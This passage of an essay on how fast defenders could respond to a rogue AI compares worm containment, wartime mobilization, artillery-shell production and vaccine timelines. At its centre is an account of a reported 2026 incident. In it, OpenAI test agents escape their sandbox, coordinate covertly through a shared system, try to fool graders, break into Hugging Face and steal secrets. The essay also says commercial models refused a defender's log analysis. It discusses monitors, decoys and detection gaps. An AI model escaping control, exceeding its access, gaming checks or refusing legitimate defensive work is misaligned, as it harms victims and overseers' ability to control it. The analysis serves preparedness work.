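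Faster worms left much less time. At 100 addresses a second, defenders had to switch on a filter within 18 minutes, or a blacklist within 3 minutes, to keep infections to 10 percent. At 1,000 addresses a second, even filtering had to start within about 2 minutes.

These figures assume every network takes part. When three quarters of the internet's component networks put filters around their customer networks and reacted in two hours, the worm still reached over 25 percent of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept it below 5 percent, because those providers carry much of everyone else's traffic. But a worm that tried 100 addresses a second infected at least 18 percent of machines even when the 100 largest providers filtered it and reacted in under a second. Those providers covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks, and the worm spread through the rest.

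So even a very fast response can fail if it has gaps. It helps that so few organizations have to cooperate. Similarly, a response to a rogue AI could cover most of the world's AI compute through the five companies that own it. Reaching only those five would leave a much larger gap than 0.3 percent, although an AI agent would find it harder than a worm to use a small gap because its files are much larger. Slammer was 376 bytes long, while the files of a large AI model can run to hundreds of gigabytes.

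### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. This was a mild case of a rogue agent because the agents had no long-term plan, but they attacked the company for about two days without anyone directing them. OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization.

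The timeline below draws on OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The last column shows the number of days since the first confirmed leak of internal data from Hugging Face's servers.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on a shared OpenAI system | 60 before |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices such activity around this time | 46 before |
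| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop | 14 before |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over the shared system, and take it offline | 6 before |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | 4 before |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again | 3 before |
| July 11 | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face's servers | 0 |
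| July 13 | The recorded intrusion ends | 2 after |
| July 13–16 | Hugging Face detects and contains the intrusion | 2–5 after |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses it publicly | 5 after |
| July 19 | A second tool alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | 8 after |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its own agents to the intrusion | 9 after |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | 10 after |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the main model involved | 18 after |

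On Thursday, July 16, Hugging Face wrote only that it had detected the attack "earlier this week". It probably did so early in the week, because the activity ended on Monday and OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with stopping it. Hugging Face therefore seems to have taken about two days to detect the attack, mostly over a weekend.

OpenAI took much longer, although the agents were running on its own machines. The alert that led it to stop the tests came 68 days after the agents' first message to one another and 54 days after they first reached the internet without permission. Staff had noticed odd behavior several times before then without recognizing how serious it was. The June 27 alert concerned agents scanning a network during a test of hacking skills, which staff could easily have mistaken for part of the test. Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in, which later runs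 carried out, but it would have given OpenAI 14 days to investigate.

OpenAI responded much more strongly on July 5. About five and a half hours after opening a security incident, it had blocked the flaw it had found and had a rebuilt system online. But the people in charge of incident response didn't yet understand that agents had been coordinating through the old system. Less than two days after the rebuild, agents got out again through a different flaw.

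On July 19, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first shutdowns. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and gained control of more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Most organizations would consider this a fast response, but even a delay of five or six hours gave the agents time to do a lot. At Hugging Face, agents had needed less than 13 hours to get from running commands on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines.

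It took nine days from the break-in to work out whose agents they were. When Hugging Face published its account, it knew that an AI system had attacked it but not which model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. The companies realized the agents were OpenAI's on July 20, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Each company needed the other's records. If an agent had been running on servers rented under a false name, the victim would have had no one to compare records with.

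Hugging Face also ran into an unexpected problem with conversion when it tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The models' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying attack commands from an attacker using them. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It didn't report how long the refusals delayed the work. The delay was probably short, since a company that hosts AI models can easily start up another one. A hospital or a water company might have been delayed for much longer.

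Removing the agents took longest. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By July 23, staff had reported that everything running on the main model's family was shut down. But on July 29, ten days after the alert, they found another version still in use on computers that the company owned and could search freely. OpenAI was also still finding other victims, and on July 28 it reported that the agents had got into accounts on four other services during the incident.

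It is hard to say how typical these delays are. OpenAI had turned off many of its usual safeguards for the tests, so a better-guarded system might have triggered an alert sooner. But the agents made little effort to hide from people, although some tried to fool the automated graders. An agent that worked to stay hidden would probably take longer to find.

### Ways to detect a rogue agent

The alerts on June 27 and July 19 came from an ordinary security tool, which flagged network scanning and unusual account activity. Hugging Face used a language model to sort through its security alerts, and noticed the intrusion when several of them turned out to be related. A developer can also use methods more specific to AI, like having a second model read an agent's written reasoning as it works, or planting decoys, such as fake passwords, that no legitimate program should touch.

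Reading an agent's reasoning may give the earliest warning, because a plan can show up there before the agent acts on it. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made that judgment after studying the incident in detail. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody acted on the June 27 alert.

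This kind of monitoring works only while the developer is running the model. If an agent copies itself to somebody else's servers, the developer can no longer see its reasoning. Defenders then have to rely on outside signs, such as strange traffic, stolen passwords and unexplained use of chips. Security teams already look for these signs, but human criminals leave them too, so defenders could mistake an agent on rented servers for an ordinary intruder for quite a while.

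*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection depended mostly on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Models may behave differently in tests than in real use, and anyone can run or modify a downloadable model with little oversight. The paper also found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without one, each on-call engineer must decide what counts as an emergency, as happened at OpenAI in June.

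### Deciding without knowing who attacked

Governments would probably find the decision harder than a company would, because their options include war. RAND, an American policy research organization, explored this in four exercises that began in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. In each two-hour session, players took the roles of senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president.

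The scenario opened with a cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted vehicles, robots, power and water across the country. Nobody knew who was responsible. After the players discussed what to do, the story jumped ahead a week, and they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

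In all four sessions, players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They saw an attack by China as an act of war that called for a rapid military build-up to deter or preempt action around Taiwan. For a terrorist attack, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A country can't easily prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it in the same week, so acting on a wrong guess could delay the right response more than waiting would.

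Players did find some steps that a government could usefully start on before it knew who the attacker was, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might control, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. But players weren't sure how the government could carry these out, since they didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether anyone could shut those down selectively. They expected the government to depend on private companies for information about the affected networks and for people who understood the AI.

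The designers wrote the one-week gap into the scenario, so it isn't evidence of how long attribution would take. It seems a reasonable guess, because nine days passed before OpenAI and Hugging Face compared findings and worked out whose agents were responsible. Many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible once the agents had spread so far, but the scenario had largely assumed this. Smith and colleagues provide better evidence on what would delay a decision. Even experienced officials had no plan for this kind of attack, and much of what they asked for would have taken months or years to build.

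### Three extreme responses

If ordinary measures were too slow, a government might consider drastic ones. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND publication, assessed three that the United States might conceivably carry out quickly, alone and with worldwide reach. None looked reliable, even though the paper assumed that officials already knew they faced an imminent catastrophe, which removed the delay in detection and much of the delay in deciding.

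One option was to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics below. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary buildings might shield many of the computers inside, while the pulse could badly damage the electricity grid that people depend on. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

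Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very difficult. The most manageable approach might be to disable the servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run these servers, and nine are based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would start to fail only after about a day, and a capable agent could avoid lookups by using the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

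In the 2003 worm simulations, the worm spread through the few paths that remained open, which is another reason to doubt that a partial shutdown would work. A slow connection would hinder a large AI model much more than a worm, however, so a shutdown might still give defenders more time. It wouldn't remove copies that were already running, and defenders would have to find them without the internet.

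The last option was to release specialized AI programs that would compete with the rogue agent for computing power or find and delete its copies. This option is closest to the defensive services described earlier, and it could be fast if the programs already existed. Vermeer considered the idea speculative and warned that the programs might also get out of control. Testing them to rule that out would take time that defenders might not have.

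Vermeer left out more limited measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, but thought they would probably be an important part of any response. These measures seem much more useful early on, when an agent occupies a few known places. Drastic measures become tempting only after the agent has spread widely, when they are also least likely to eliminate it.

### From a known flaw to an installed fix

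Even after defenders contain an attack, the flaw it exploited remains on every unrepaired machine. In July 2002, a researcher discovered the flaw that the Slammer worm later exploited, and Microsoft released a fix before the flaw became public. At least 75,000 machines were still vulnerable when the worm arrived about six months after the discovery. During the Code Red outbreak, according to Moore and colleagues, most affected machines took 16 days to get the fix, and thousands still lacked it after six weeks. Sixteen days is about 27 times as long as Code Red took to spread.

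Automatic updates have since made repairs much faster on phones and home computers. Companies still often delay updates on important servers because they can break other software or require a restart. Even leading AI developers fall behind. On July 19, 2026, agents inside OpenAI's network took control of a machine through a publicly known flaw in its operating system.

AI can speed up some of this work by finding flaws and drafting repairs, but it also leaves many more repairs to install. OpenAI's models found several unknown flaws in the software behind the agents' shared system, and the company reported them to the software's developer. Other organizations that run it may remain exposed until they install the fixes.

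Installing fixes quickly is probably worthwhile, since attackers can use AI to find the flaws they repair. But a rush of updates could make intrusions harder to notice, because if several systems failed in one week, the security team would have to work out whether an attack or its own updates caused the failures.

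## Timing industrial mobilization in war

In the computer security cases, defenders already owned the machines they needed, so they could convert them to new work in hours or days. Conversion takes much longer when a country has to build factories first. The Second World War is the best-recorded example, and the United States is the most useful country to study because it had the largest latent resources and had mobilized almost none of them at the start.

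### American output before and during the war

American output of combat munitions averaged about $0.3 billion a year from 1935 to 1939, in 1944 prices. Germany's was eight times as large, according to figures that Harrison (1988) reproduces in *Resource mobilization for World War II*. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) compares the share of national output that each great power spent on war. The table combines both sets of figures with rounded official totals for aircraft and merchant ships. A deadweight ton is a ton of cargo, fuel and stores that a ship can carry.

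| Year | Military share of US output | Combat munitions (billions of 1944 dollars) | Military aircraft | Merchant ships (millions of deadweight tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 1% | 0.3 (average for 1935–39) | 2,100 | 0.3 |
| 1940 | 2% | 1.5 | 6,000 | 0.6 |
| 1941 | 11% | 4.5 | 19,400 | 1.1 |
| 1942 | 31% | 20 | 47,800 | 8 |
| 1943 | 42% | 38 | 85,900 | 19 |
| 1944 | 42% | 42 | 96,300 | 16 |

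US munitions output rose more than eightfold between 1941 and 1943. According to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, almost all the war output came from growth in total output and cuts in civilian investment, and household consumption rose every year from 1942. The country still had idle workers and factories because it was coming out of the Depression. Most AI chips, by contrast, are already in use, so a government that mobilized compute would have to take it from other users almost at once.

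### Choosing a starting date

The length of the American delay depends heavily on the starting date. The count could start around June 1938, when France and Britain placed their first large orders for American warplanes, in June 1940, when France fell, or in December 1941, when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Economic mobilization peaked in November 1943, according to the economic historian Alexander Field (*The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, 2025). The other end point in the table, when munitions output reached half its 1944 rate, is an estimate from the yearly figures.

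| Starting date | Months to half the 1944 rate (about July 1942) | Months to the peak (November 1943) |
|---|---|---|
| First large foreign orders, June 1938 | 49 | 65 |
| Fall of France, June 1940 | 25 | 41 |
| Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | 7 | 23 |

American industry's conversion to war production was well under way by Pearl Harbor, so counting from the attack makes the response look faster than it was. Ford had broken ground for its largest bomber plant eight months earlier, and several new shipyards were already building ships. But Field warns against thinking that the economy was close to fully mobilized by then. Barely 5 percent of real defense spending from 1940 to the end of the war had taken place by December 1941, and manufacturers had finished only one in 12 of the aircraft they would build.

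The fall of France is probably the best date from which to measure a defender's delay, because the threat was then obvious and Congress began to vote very large sums. In May 1940, during the German attack, President Franklin Roosevelt had asked for 50,000 planes a year. American factories first built that many in a calendar year in 1943. Field doubts that the country could have mobilized much faster than it did in 1942 and 1943. If he is right, most of the avoidable delay came before Pearl Harbor.

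For France, the relevant date was 1938, when it ordered the aircraft, and France fell before many of them arrived. The response time in the OpenAI incident also depends on the starting point. The company responded 68 days after the agents' first message, but less than six hours after the alert that finally led it to act.

### Willow Run and the Liberty ships

In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited the San Diego factory where Consolidated Aircraft was building B-24 bombers largely by hand. He proposed that Ford build one every hour. Ford broke ground at Willow Run, near Detroit, in April 1941, and the plant finished its first complete bomber about 17 months later, in September 1942. It had finished only a few dozen by the end of that year. It reached about one bomber an hour in the spring of 1944, three years after groundbreaking and after the country's overall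 mobilization had peaked.

Willow Run therefore took about as long to reach its full production rate after its first bomber as it had taken to go from bare ground to that bomber. Counting only the time to the first bomber would miss about half the delay.

Work on Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the war, went faster. A Baltimore yard laid the keel of the first, the *Patrick Henry*, at the end of April 1941 and delivered it eight months later. By 1943 the average building time was about 42 days. One yard launched a ship less than five days after laying its keel, but it did this for publicity and had assembled large sections beforehand.

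Part of the difference was that a cargo ship is much simpler than a bomber. The yards also welded prefabricated sections together, which new workers could learn to do fairly quickly. And the designers chose an old-fashioned steam engine, because the navy needed all the modern turbines that industry could make. The ships were slow, at about 11 knots, but their construction didn't have to wait for turbines, the scarcest part.

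### What took the time

The U.S. Army had already learned in the First World War that equipment takes longer to mobilize than soldiers. An Army history describes materiel as the most costly, complex and time-consuming part of that mobilization. Benedict Crowell, the assistant secretary of war, said the experience had overturned the belief that preparedness was mostly about trained men.

Machine tools, which cut and shape metal, were an early obstacle to mobilization in the Second World War. Factories can't make engines or guns without them. The industry that made them was small, had shrunk in the Depression, and needed machine tools itself to expand. Annual output rose from about $200 million in 1939 to about $1.3 billion in 1942. According to Field, machine tools were almost the only product the government was rationing when Japan attacked.

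Design changes caused much of the trouble at Willow Run. Ford had made hard steel dies, which stamp out identical parts quickly but are expensive to replace. Aircraft makers normally used softer dies because they expected to change the design. The Army Air Forces constantly asked for changes in response to combat reports, and each change could make finished tooling useless. The eventual compromise was to hold the design fixed for a batch of aircraft and send finished bombers to separate centers for modification. This kept the line moving, but crews had to wait longer for aircraft fit for combat.

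Civilian production also competed with arms for longer than it needed to. *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field, 2018) notes that the car industry used 18 percent of the country's steel and 80 percent of its rubber in 1939. Car sales rose through 1940 and 1941 because defense spending had raised incomes, and the companies didn't stop making civilian cars until February 1942. By April, Japan had cut off almost all of the U.S. supply of natural rubber. According to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, this risk was widely foreseen, and stockpiles or synthetic rubber could have reduced it.

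Once it had the money, the government ordered more than the economy could make. By mid-1942 it had issued war contracts worth more than the national output of 1941, according to Harrison. Agencies competed for factories and materials. The official histories, R. Elberton Smith's *The Army and Economic Mobilization* (1959) and the Civilian Production Administration's *Industrial Mobilization for War* (1947), both describe how the priority system broke down. Officials gave the top rating to so many orders that suppliers could no longer use it to decide which to fill first. Officials then created higher ratings, but soon gave those to too many orders as well.

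Shipbuilding had the same problem. In July 1942 the government canceled a contract for 200 Liberty ships because there was not enough steel, although work had already begun on the new yard in New Orleans that was to build them. Economists at the War Production Board argued that summer and autumn that the whole war production program was too large to achieve. The military chiefs eventually cut their plans for 1943 from about $93 billion to $80 billion.

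The Controlled Materials Plan solved this by giving each agency a fixed amount of steel, copper and aluminum instead of ranking orders. Each agency had to fit its orders within that amount. Officials announced the plan in November 1942, and it was fully in force by July 1943. Harrison estimates that it took 18 months for a coherent set of war agencies to emerge. Most of the great increase in output happened before then, so central control wasn't necessary for growth. But without it, factories wasted much effort on things they couldn't finish.

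Labor shortages were mostly local. Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, wrote that there was never an overall shortage of workers, only shortages in particular places. Ford had built its Willow Run plant in farmland with little housing nearby, and many workers quit soon after starting because of the long drive from Detroit. The company eventually moved some of the work to factories closer to where people lived.

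### Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union

Britain took years to commit to full rearmament but then shifted its economy to war production quickly. It began to rearm in 1935, when planners named Germany and Japan as possible aggressors, but until March 1938 rearmament was not supposed to interfere with normal trade. Ministers planned for a war of limited liability until March 1939. The military share of output then rose from 15 percent in 1939 to 53 percent in 1941. This increase of 38 percentage points in two years was larger than the United States' increase of 31 points between 1941 and 1943.

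Germany had the opposite experience. It had already spent heavily before the war, and its military share reached 40 percent in 1940 and 52 percent in 1941. Yet its munitions output was about $6 billion in both years, then nearly tripled to $17 billion by 1944. Harrison attributes the low early output to waste inside the military industries rather than to high civilian consumption. Several officials controlled separate parts of the economy, and nobody could overrule them all. In the earlier notation, Germany had a high f, the share of resources it diverted, but a low e, how efficiently it turned them into weapons.

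The Soviet Union converted to war production fastest, and under the worst conditions. The military share of its output rose by 44 percentage points between 1940 and 1942, while the German invasion cut total output by about a third. Munitions output more than doubled over the same period. Soviet factories built 4,800 tanks and self-propelled guns in the second half of 1941 and 24,400 in 1942.

Soviet planners had prepared in peacetime by spreading defense orders among civilian factories, so many managers already knew what they would have to make. According to Harrison, they started converting their factories when the invasion came, without waiting for instructions from Moscow. They also moved many plants east, partly on local initiative. This improvisation saved the arms industry but left the rest of the economy in chaos and short of steel, coal, power and transport by the end of 1941. Restoring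 a working balance took until the end of 1942, about 18 months after the invasion.

Britain and the Soviet Union both raised their military share faster than the United States did, but they had the enemy close by. Germany's largest two-year rise, 29 percentage points, was slightly smaller than the American one. The American economy was large enough that the United States could mobilize late, while Britain and the Soviet Union held out against campaigns meant to defeat them before their allies could arm.

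### The cost of haste

Field (2023) argues in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* that the war made American manufacturing less efficient. Field estimates that total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labor and capital, fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944 and by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945. Many other economists have concluded that the war made American industry more efficient, and accounts of wartime production usually emphasize how steeply the hours needed to build a Liberty ship or a B-24 fell as workers gained experience.

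At those rates, a given amount of labor and capital produced about a tenth less in 1944 than in 1941, and nearly a fifth less in 1945. Productivity had grown about 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, so by 1944 manufacturing productivity was about 18 percent below that trend.

Field's main explanation is the sudden change in what factories made. Workers learned to build one product well and then had to start again on another. When a plant switched from the B-24 bomber to the larger B-29, its costs would jump and then fall, so anyone who looked only at periods of steady production would see constant improvement. Shortages made this worse. Managers hoarded scarce materials because they couldn't rely on the next delivery, and production lines stopped when a single part ran out.

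The wartime productivity figures are uncertain because about 40 percent of manufacturing output in 1944 was munitions, which had no ordinary market price. The result depends, for example, on how many B-24s a B-29 is counted as worth. Field gives more weight to comparing 1941 with 1948, both years of mostly civilian production. Productivity fell by 1.4 percent a year between them. The economist Robert Gordon, who has argued that the war permanently improved American manufacturing, remains unconvinced.

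Even if Field is right, the losses were small compared with the increase in output. Munitions production in 1944 was more than nine times that of 1941. A defender with far more resources than the attacker can accept losing a tenth or a fifth of them to waste if the rest arrive sooner. Haste is more dangerous when it leads a defender to choose a method that doesn't work at all, as happened in the recent effort to make more artillery shells.

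### Artillery shells since February 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States was making about 14,000 shells a month of the 155-millimeter type that most Western howitzers fire. It has since sent Ukraine more than 3 million. Output doubled to about 28,000 a month in 2023, according to Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*. The Army then set targets for the next two years, listed in The Defense Post's *US Army Q4 Plan to Produce 100,000 Artillery Shells Delayed*, and missed all of them.

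| Date | Target per month | Output per month |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | None | About 14,000 |
| 2023 | None listed | 28,000 |
| October 2024 | 60,000 | About 40,000 |
| April 2025 | 75,000 | About 40,000 |
| October 2025 | 100,000 | Target missed |
| March 2026 | 100,000, under a revised schedule | 36,000 |

In June 2025, Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025) reported that the Army expected to reach 100,000 shells a month a few months late. Minadeo (2025) found in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* that by July the rate had been stuck at 40,000 a month for nearly a year, and officials were aiming to reach 100,000 in spring 2026.

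The March 2026 figure comes from the Pentagon inspector general's review of the whole effort, *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (DoW Office of Inspector General, 2026). A month earlier, an Army official had told Congress that the Army could make 56,000 shells a month (Breaking Defense, 2026), but the official may have been describing capacity rather than output. The inspector general's figure seems safer, and it means that after 49 months output was only about two and a half times its starting level.

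Much of the shortfall came from one plant. The Army put $469 million into a factory in Mesquite, Texas, that was supposed to make 30,000 metal shell bodies a month. The contractor, General Dynamics, received the order in November 2022 and opened the plant in May 2024. By March 2026 the plant had not made any bodies that met the specifications. The inspector general, quoted in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026), said that the contractor had bought machinery for an older type of shell and tried to adapt it, and that the Army accepted the risk because it expected this to be faster than waiting for new machinery.

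Problems at other plants account for the rest. A plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania, was making 15,000 shell bodies a month instead of 35,000 because of trouble upgrading its equipment, and one in Canada was making 10,000 instead of 15,000. Only the plant in Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania, was on schedule, at 21,000, according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). If all three met their goals, which the Army expected by September 2026 (Vandiver, 2026), they would still make only 71,000 a month without Mesquite. The Army also expected to be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but it can't use all of that capacity if it has too few bodies.

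Europe has done better, although the European Union was about eight months late in meeting its first promise, to send Ukraine a million shells by March 2024. In February 2026 its defense commissioner said that production had passed 2 million shells a year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). That is more than four times the American rate. However, such official figures may count capacity as well as finished shells, and in November 2025 a Polish newspaper estimated that output would reach 2 million in 2027 (Polskie Radio's *Europe’s 155mm shell output seen hitting 2 million in 2027* (2025)).

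The German company Rheinmetall began test production at its new shell plant in Unterlüß about 15 months after breaking ground in early 2024, as Fiorenza reports in *Rheinmetall opens 155 mm artillery shell plant in Unterlüß*. It planned to make 25,000 shells there in 2025, 140,000 in 2026 and up to 350,000 a year from 2027. So this modern plant, which makes a much simpler product than Willow Run did, was also expected to need about three years to reach its full rate. In November 2026, Rheinmetall lowered its overall plan from 1.5 million shells a year to about 1 million, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026).

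Russia at first raised its output mainly by restarting idle factories, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service. It needed large investments only for later growth. While output rose, it could use a prewar stockpile of up to 20 million shells, rockets and mortar rounds.

The American shell program is better evidence of how a government responds to a threat it takes seriously but does not regard as its own emergency than of how fast the United States can convert its industry. The Army spent $4.5 billion on shell production between February 2022 and September 2025, about one twenty-thousandth of national output over that period. In 1943 the military share of output was 42 percent. Money alone wouldn't have fixed the machinery at Mesquite, but a country at war would probably have ordered several alternatives at once. In November 2026, nearly five years after the invasion, the Pentagon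 still had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to its needs, according to government auditors (Peck 2026, *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

### Which delays would apply to compute and software

The table divides these cases into the four stages. The stages often overlapped, so adding their times doesn't give the total duration. Several of the decision and deployment entries are rough estimates.

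| Case | Detection | Decision | Conversion | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, from June 1940 | None: the threat was public | Up to 18 months for full commitment | 25 months to half the 1944 rate, 41 months to the peak | Months to train forces and ship them overseas |
| Willow Run | None | About 3 months | 17 months to the first bomber, 3 years to the full rate | Weeks or months for modifications |
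| Liberty ships | None | About 4 months | 8 months to the first ship, about 2 years to the 42-day average | Weeks |
| Britain, from 1935 | None | About 4 years | About 2 years | Immediate for fighters in 1940, years for an invasion of France |
| Soviet Union, from June 1941 | Hours, after leaders dismissed warnings | Days | 6 months for emergency output, 18 months for a balanced war economy | Days or weeks |
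| US shells, from February 2022 | None | 9 months to the Mesquite contract | More than 4 years, unfinished | Weeks |
| Rheinmetall's Unterlüß plant | None | About 2 years | 15 months to test production, about 3 years planned to the full rate | Weeks |

Detection adds almost no time to the totals in these cases, because large armies are hard to hide. We therefore can't use war production to estimate how long people would take to notice a rogue agent, and the totals would underestimate the response time for an agent that hid well.

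Existing compute needs no retooling, so most of the conversion delay would not apply to it. A defender would save the most time after the first working version. Willow Run took 18 months to go from its first bomber to producing one an hour, but a defender with a working search program could copy it to 100,000 chips in hours, without a long period in which each unit took less labor than the last.

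Developing the first version could still take a while. If a rogue agent changed its methods, defenders would have to keep changing their tools, just as manufacturers had to keep changing the B-24 in response to combat reports. Software is much easier to change than a steel die, but somebody has to test each change before it runs on a hospital's network. The compromise at Willow Run might work here too, with a stable core program and a separate team that adapts it to particular networks.

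Mesquite shows the risk of adapting whatever is available. A defender in a hurry might take a commercial model whose safety filters block security work, as Hugging Face did, or move a program to chips it doesn't suit. Starting two or three alternatives at once is safer, and it costs much less with software than with factories.

The wartime problem of conflicting orders would carry over almost unchanged. If a dozen agencies and companies all claimed top priority for the same chips, cloud providers would have no better way to choose among them than steel mills had in 1942. Laboratories might also keep idle chips in case they needed them later. A body that assigned each defender a fixed number of chips could prevent much of this, and it would deal with far fewer suppliers than the wartime planners did. But if nobody had set it up beforehand, the defenders would spend part of the mobilization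 window arguing over who should run it.

One scarce input, such as machine tools, steel or rubber, also limited the pace of every fast mobilization. For compute already in service, the limit would probably be network access or human supervisors rather than chips. New chips depend on new factories, so the wartime delays apply to them almost in full.

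## Timing the response to a pandemic

Germany nearly tripled its munitions output between 1941 and 1944, while COVID-19 infections around New York probably tripled in less than a week in early March 2020. Delaying the response to the virus by a week therefore let infections grow several times larger, whereas a week's delay in wartime usually meant losing about a week's production. A rogue agent that kept copying itself would also grow exponentially, though probably at a different speed, so the pandemic is a useful example of people organizing a response while the threat multiplied.

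### From the genome to half the population

The table starts from January 11, 2020, when Chinese authorities shared the virus's genome, although the virus had already been spreading for weeks. It covers the first two vaccines Americans received, Moderna's and the one from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech. The dates in the last two rows are approximate.

| Date | Event | Days since the genome release |
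|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2020 | Chinese authorities share the genome | 0 |
| January 13 | Moderna and US government scientists settle their vaccine's design | 2 |
| February 7 | Moderna finishes the first batch for human trials | 27 |
| March 16 | The first volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| July 27 | Final-stage trials of both vaccines begin | 198 |
| November 9 | Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine works | 303 |
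| December 11 | The United States authorizes the Pfizer vaccine | 335 |
| December 14 | Americans outside the trials start to receive it | 338 |
| Early August 2021 | Half of Americans have completed a first course of vaccine | About 570 |
| Early 2022 | Half of Rwandans have done so | About 750 |

Moderna's announcement, reprinted in Pipeline Review's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*, gives the early dates for its COVID-19 vaccine. About 570 days passed between the start of design and the point when half of Americans had completed a course of vaccination. Design took two days, and making and testing the first batch and setting up the trial took another 63. Human trials and the regulator's review took 270 days, and manufacture and distribution took about 240 more.

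Scientists could design the vaccine in two days because they had spent years on related viruses, and a fair count of the design time would include some of those years. While working on MERS, another coronavirus disease, they had found two small changes that hold the virus's spike protein in a shape that provokes a strong immune response. They made the same changes to the new virus's spike protein within a day of seeing its genome, without waiting for experiments to confirm that this would work. Within five days they had started making vaccine for the trial.

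The University of Oxford's vaccine took longer to make because its makers had to grow a harmless carrier virus in living cells. *Critical Path to First-in-Human Batches of ChAdOx Vectors, Including for Emergency Response* (Peralta Alvarez, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes how that time was spent. Before the pandemic, the team usually needed 8 to 16 weeks to produce the starting virus. In early 2020 they did it within six weeks by working weekends and using a quicker way to isolate a pure strain. They also moved the virus into the production room before all its test results were back. A failed test would have wasted money, but no volunteer would have received the vaccine.

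Testing the finished batch could have taken longer than making it. The usual check for stray viruses means watching cell cultures for about 45 days, so the team got the regulator's agreement to use genetic tests that took less than a week. They filled the vials on April 2, and the last required result arrived on April 20, 100 days after the genome release. Peralta Alvarez and colleagues admit that they were lucky, because their facility was already making a similar vaccine when the outbreak began and had all the right supplies. Losing any one of a handful of experienced staff could also have stopped the work.

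More money and staff couldn't have shortened every step. Both of the first American vaccines needed two doses, three or four weeks apart, and the regulator then wanted about two months of follow-up. A trial also can't show whether a vaccine works until enough volunteers have caught the disease. Pfizer's final analysis was based on 170 cases among about 44,000 volunteers. Defensive software might have a similar limit if the only convincing way to test a tool that searches for copies of a rogue AI is to run it against a live agent and wait to see whether copies reappear.

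Regulators also moved at different speeds. According to Health Desk's *What do we know about the Moderna vaccine so far*, the United States authorized Moderna's vaccine on December 18, 2020, the European Union on January 6, 2021, and Singapore on February 3. Singapore had very few infections at the time, so the extra weeks probably did little harm there.

Rwanda did unusually well for a low-income country. By the end of 2023, only about a third of people in low-income countries had received even one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply in advance. In the spring of 2021, India, whose largest manufacturer was supposed to supply many poorer countries, restricted exports to deal with its own outbreak. The virus kept changing, and by the end of 2021 the Omicron variant was infecting many fully vaccinated people. Defenses against a rogue agent could also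 reach the best-funded networks first, and the delay in reaching the others would give the agent time to adapt there.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US health and defense departments launched Operation Warp Speed, a program to get vaccines sooner, on May 15, 2020, four months after the genome release. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), the program supported six vaccines that used three technologies, in case one technology failed, and had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020.

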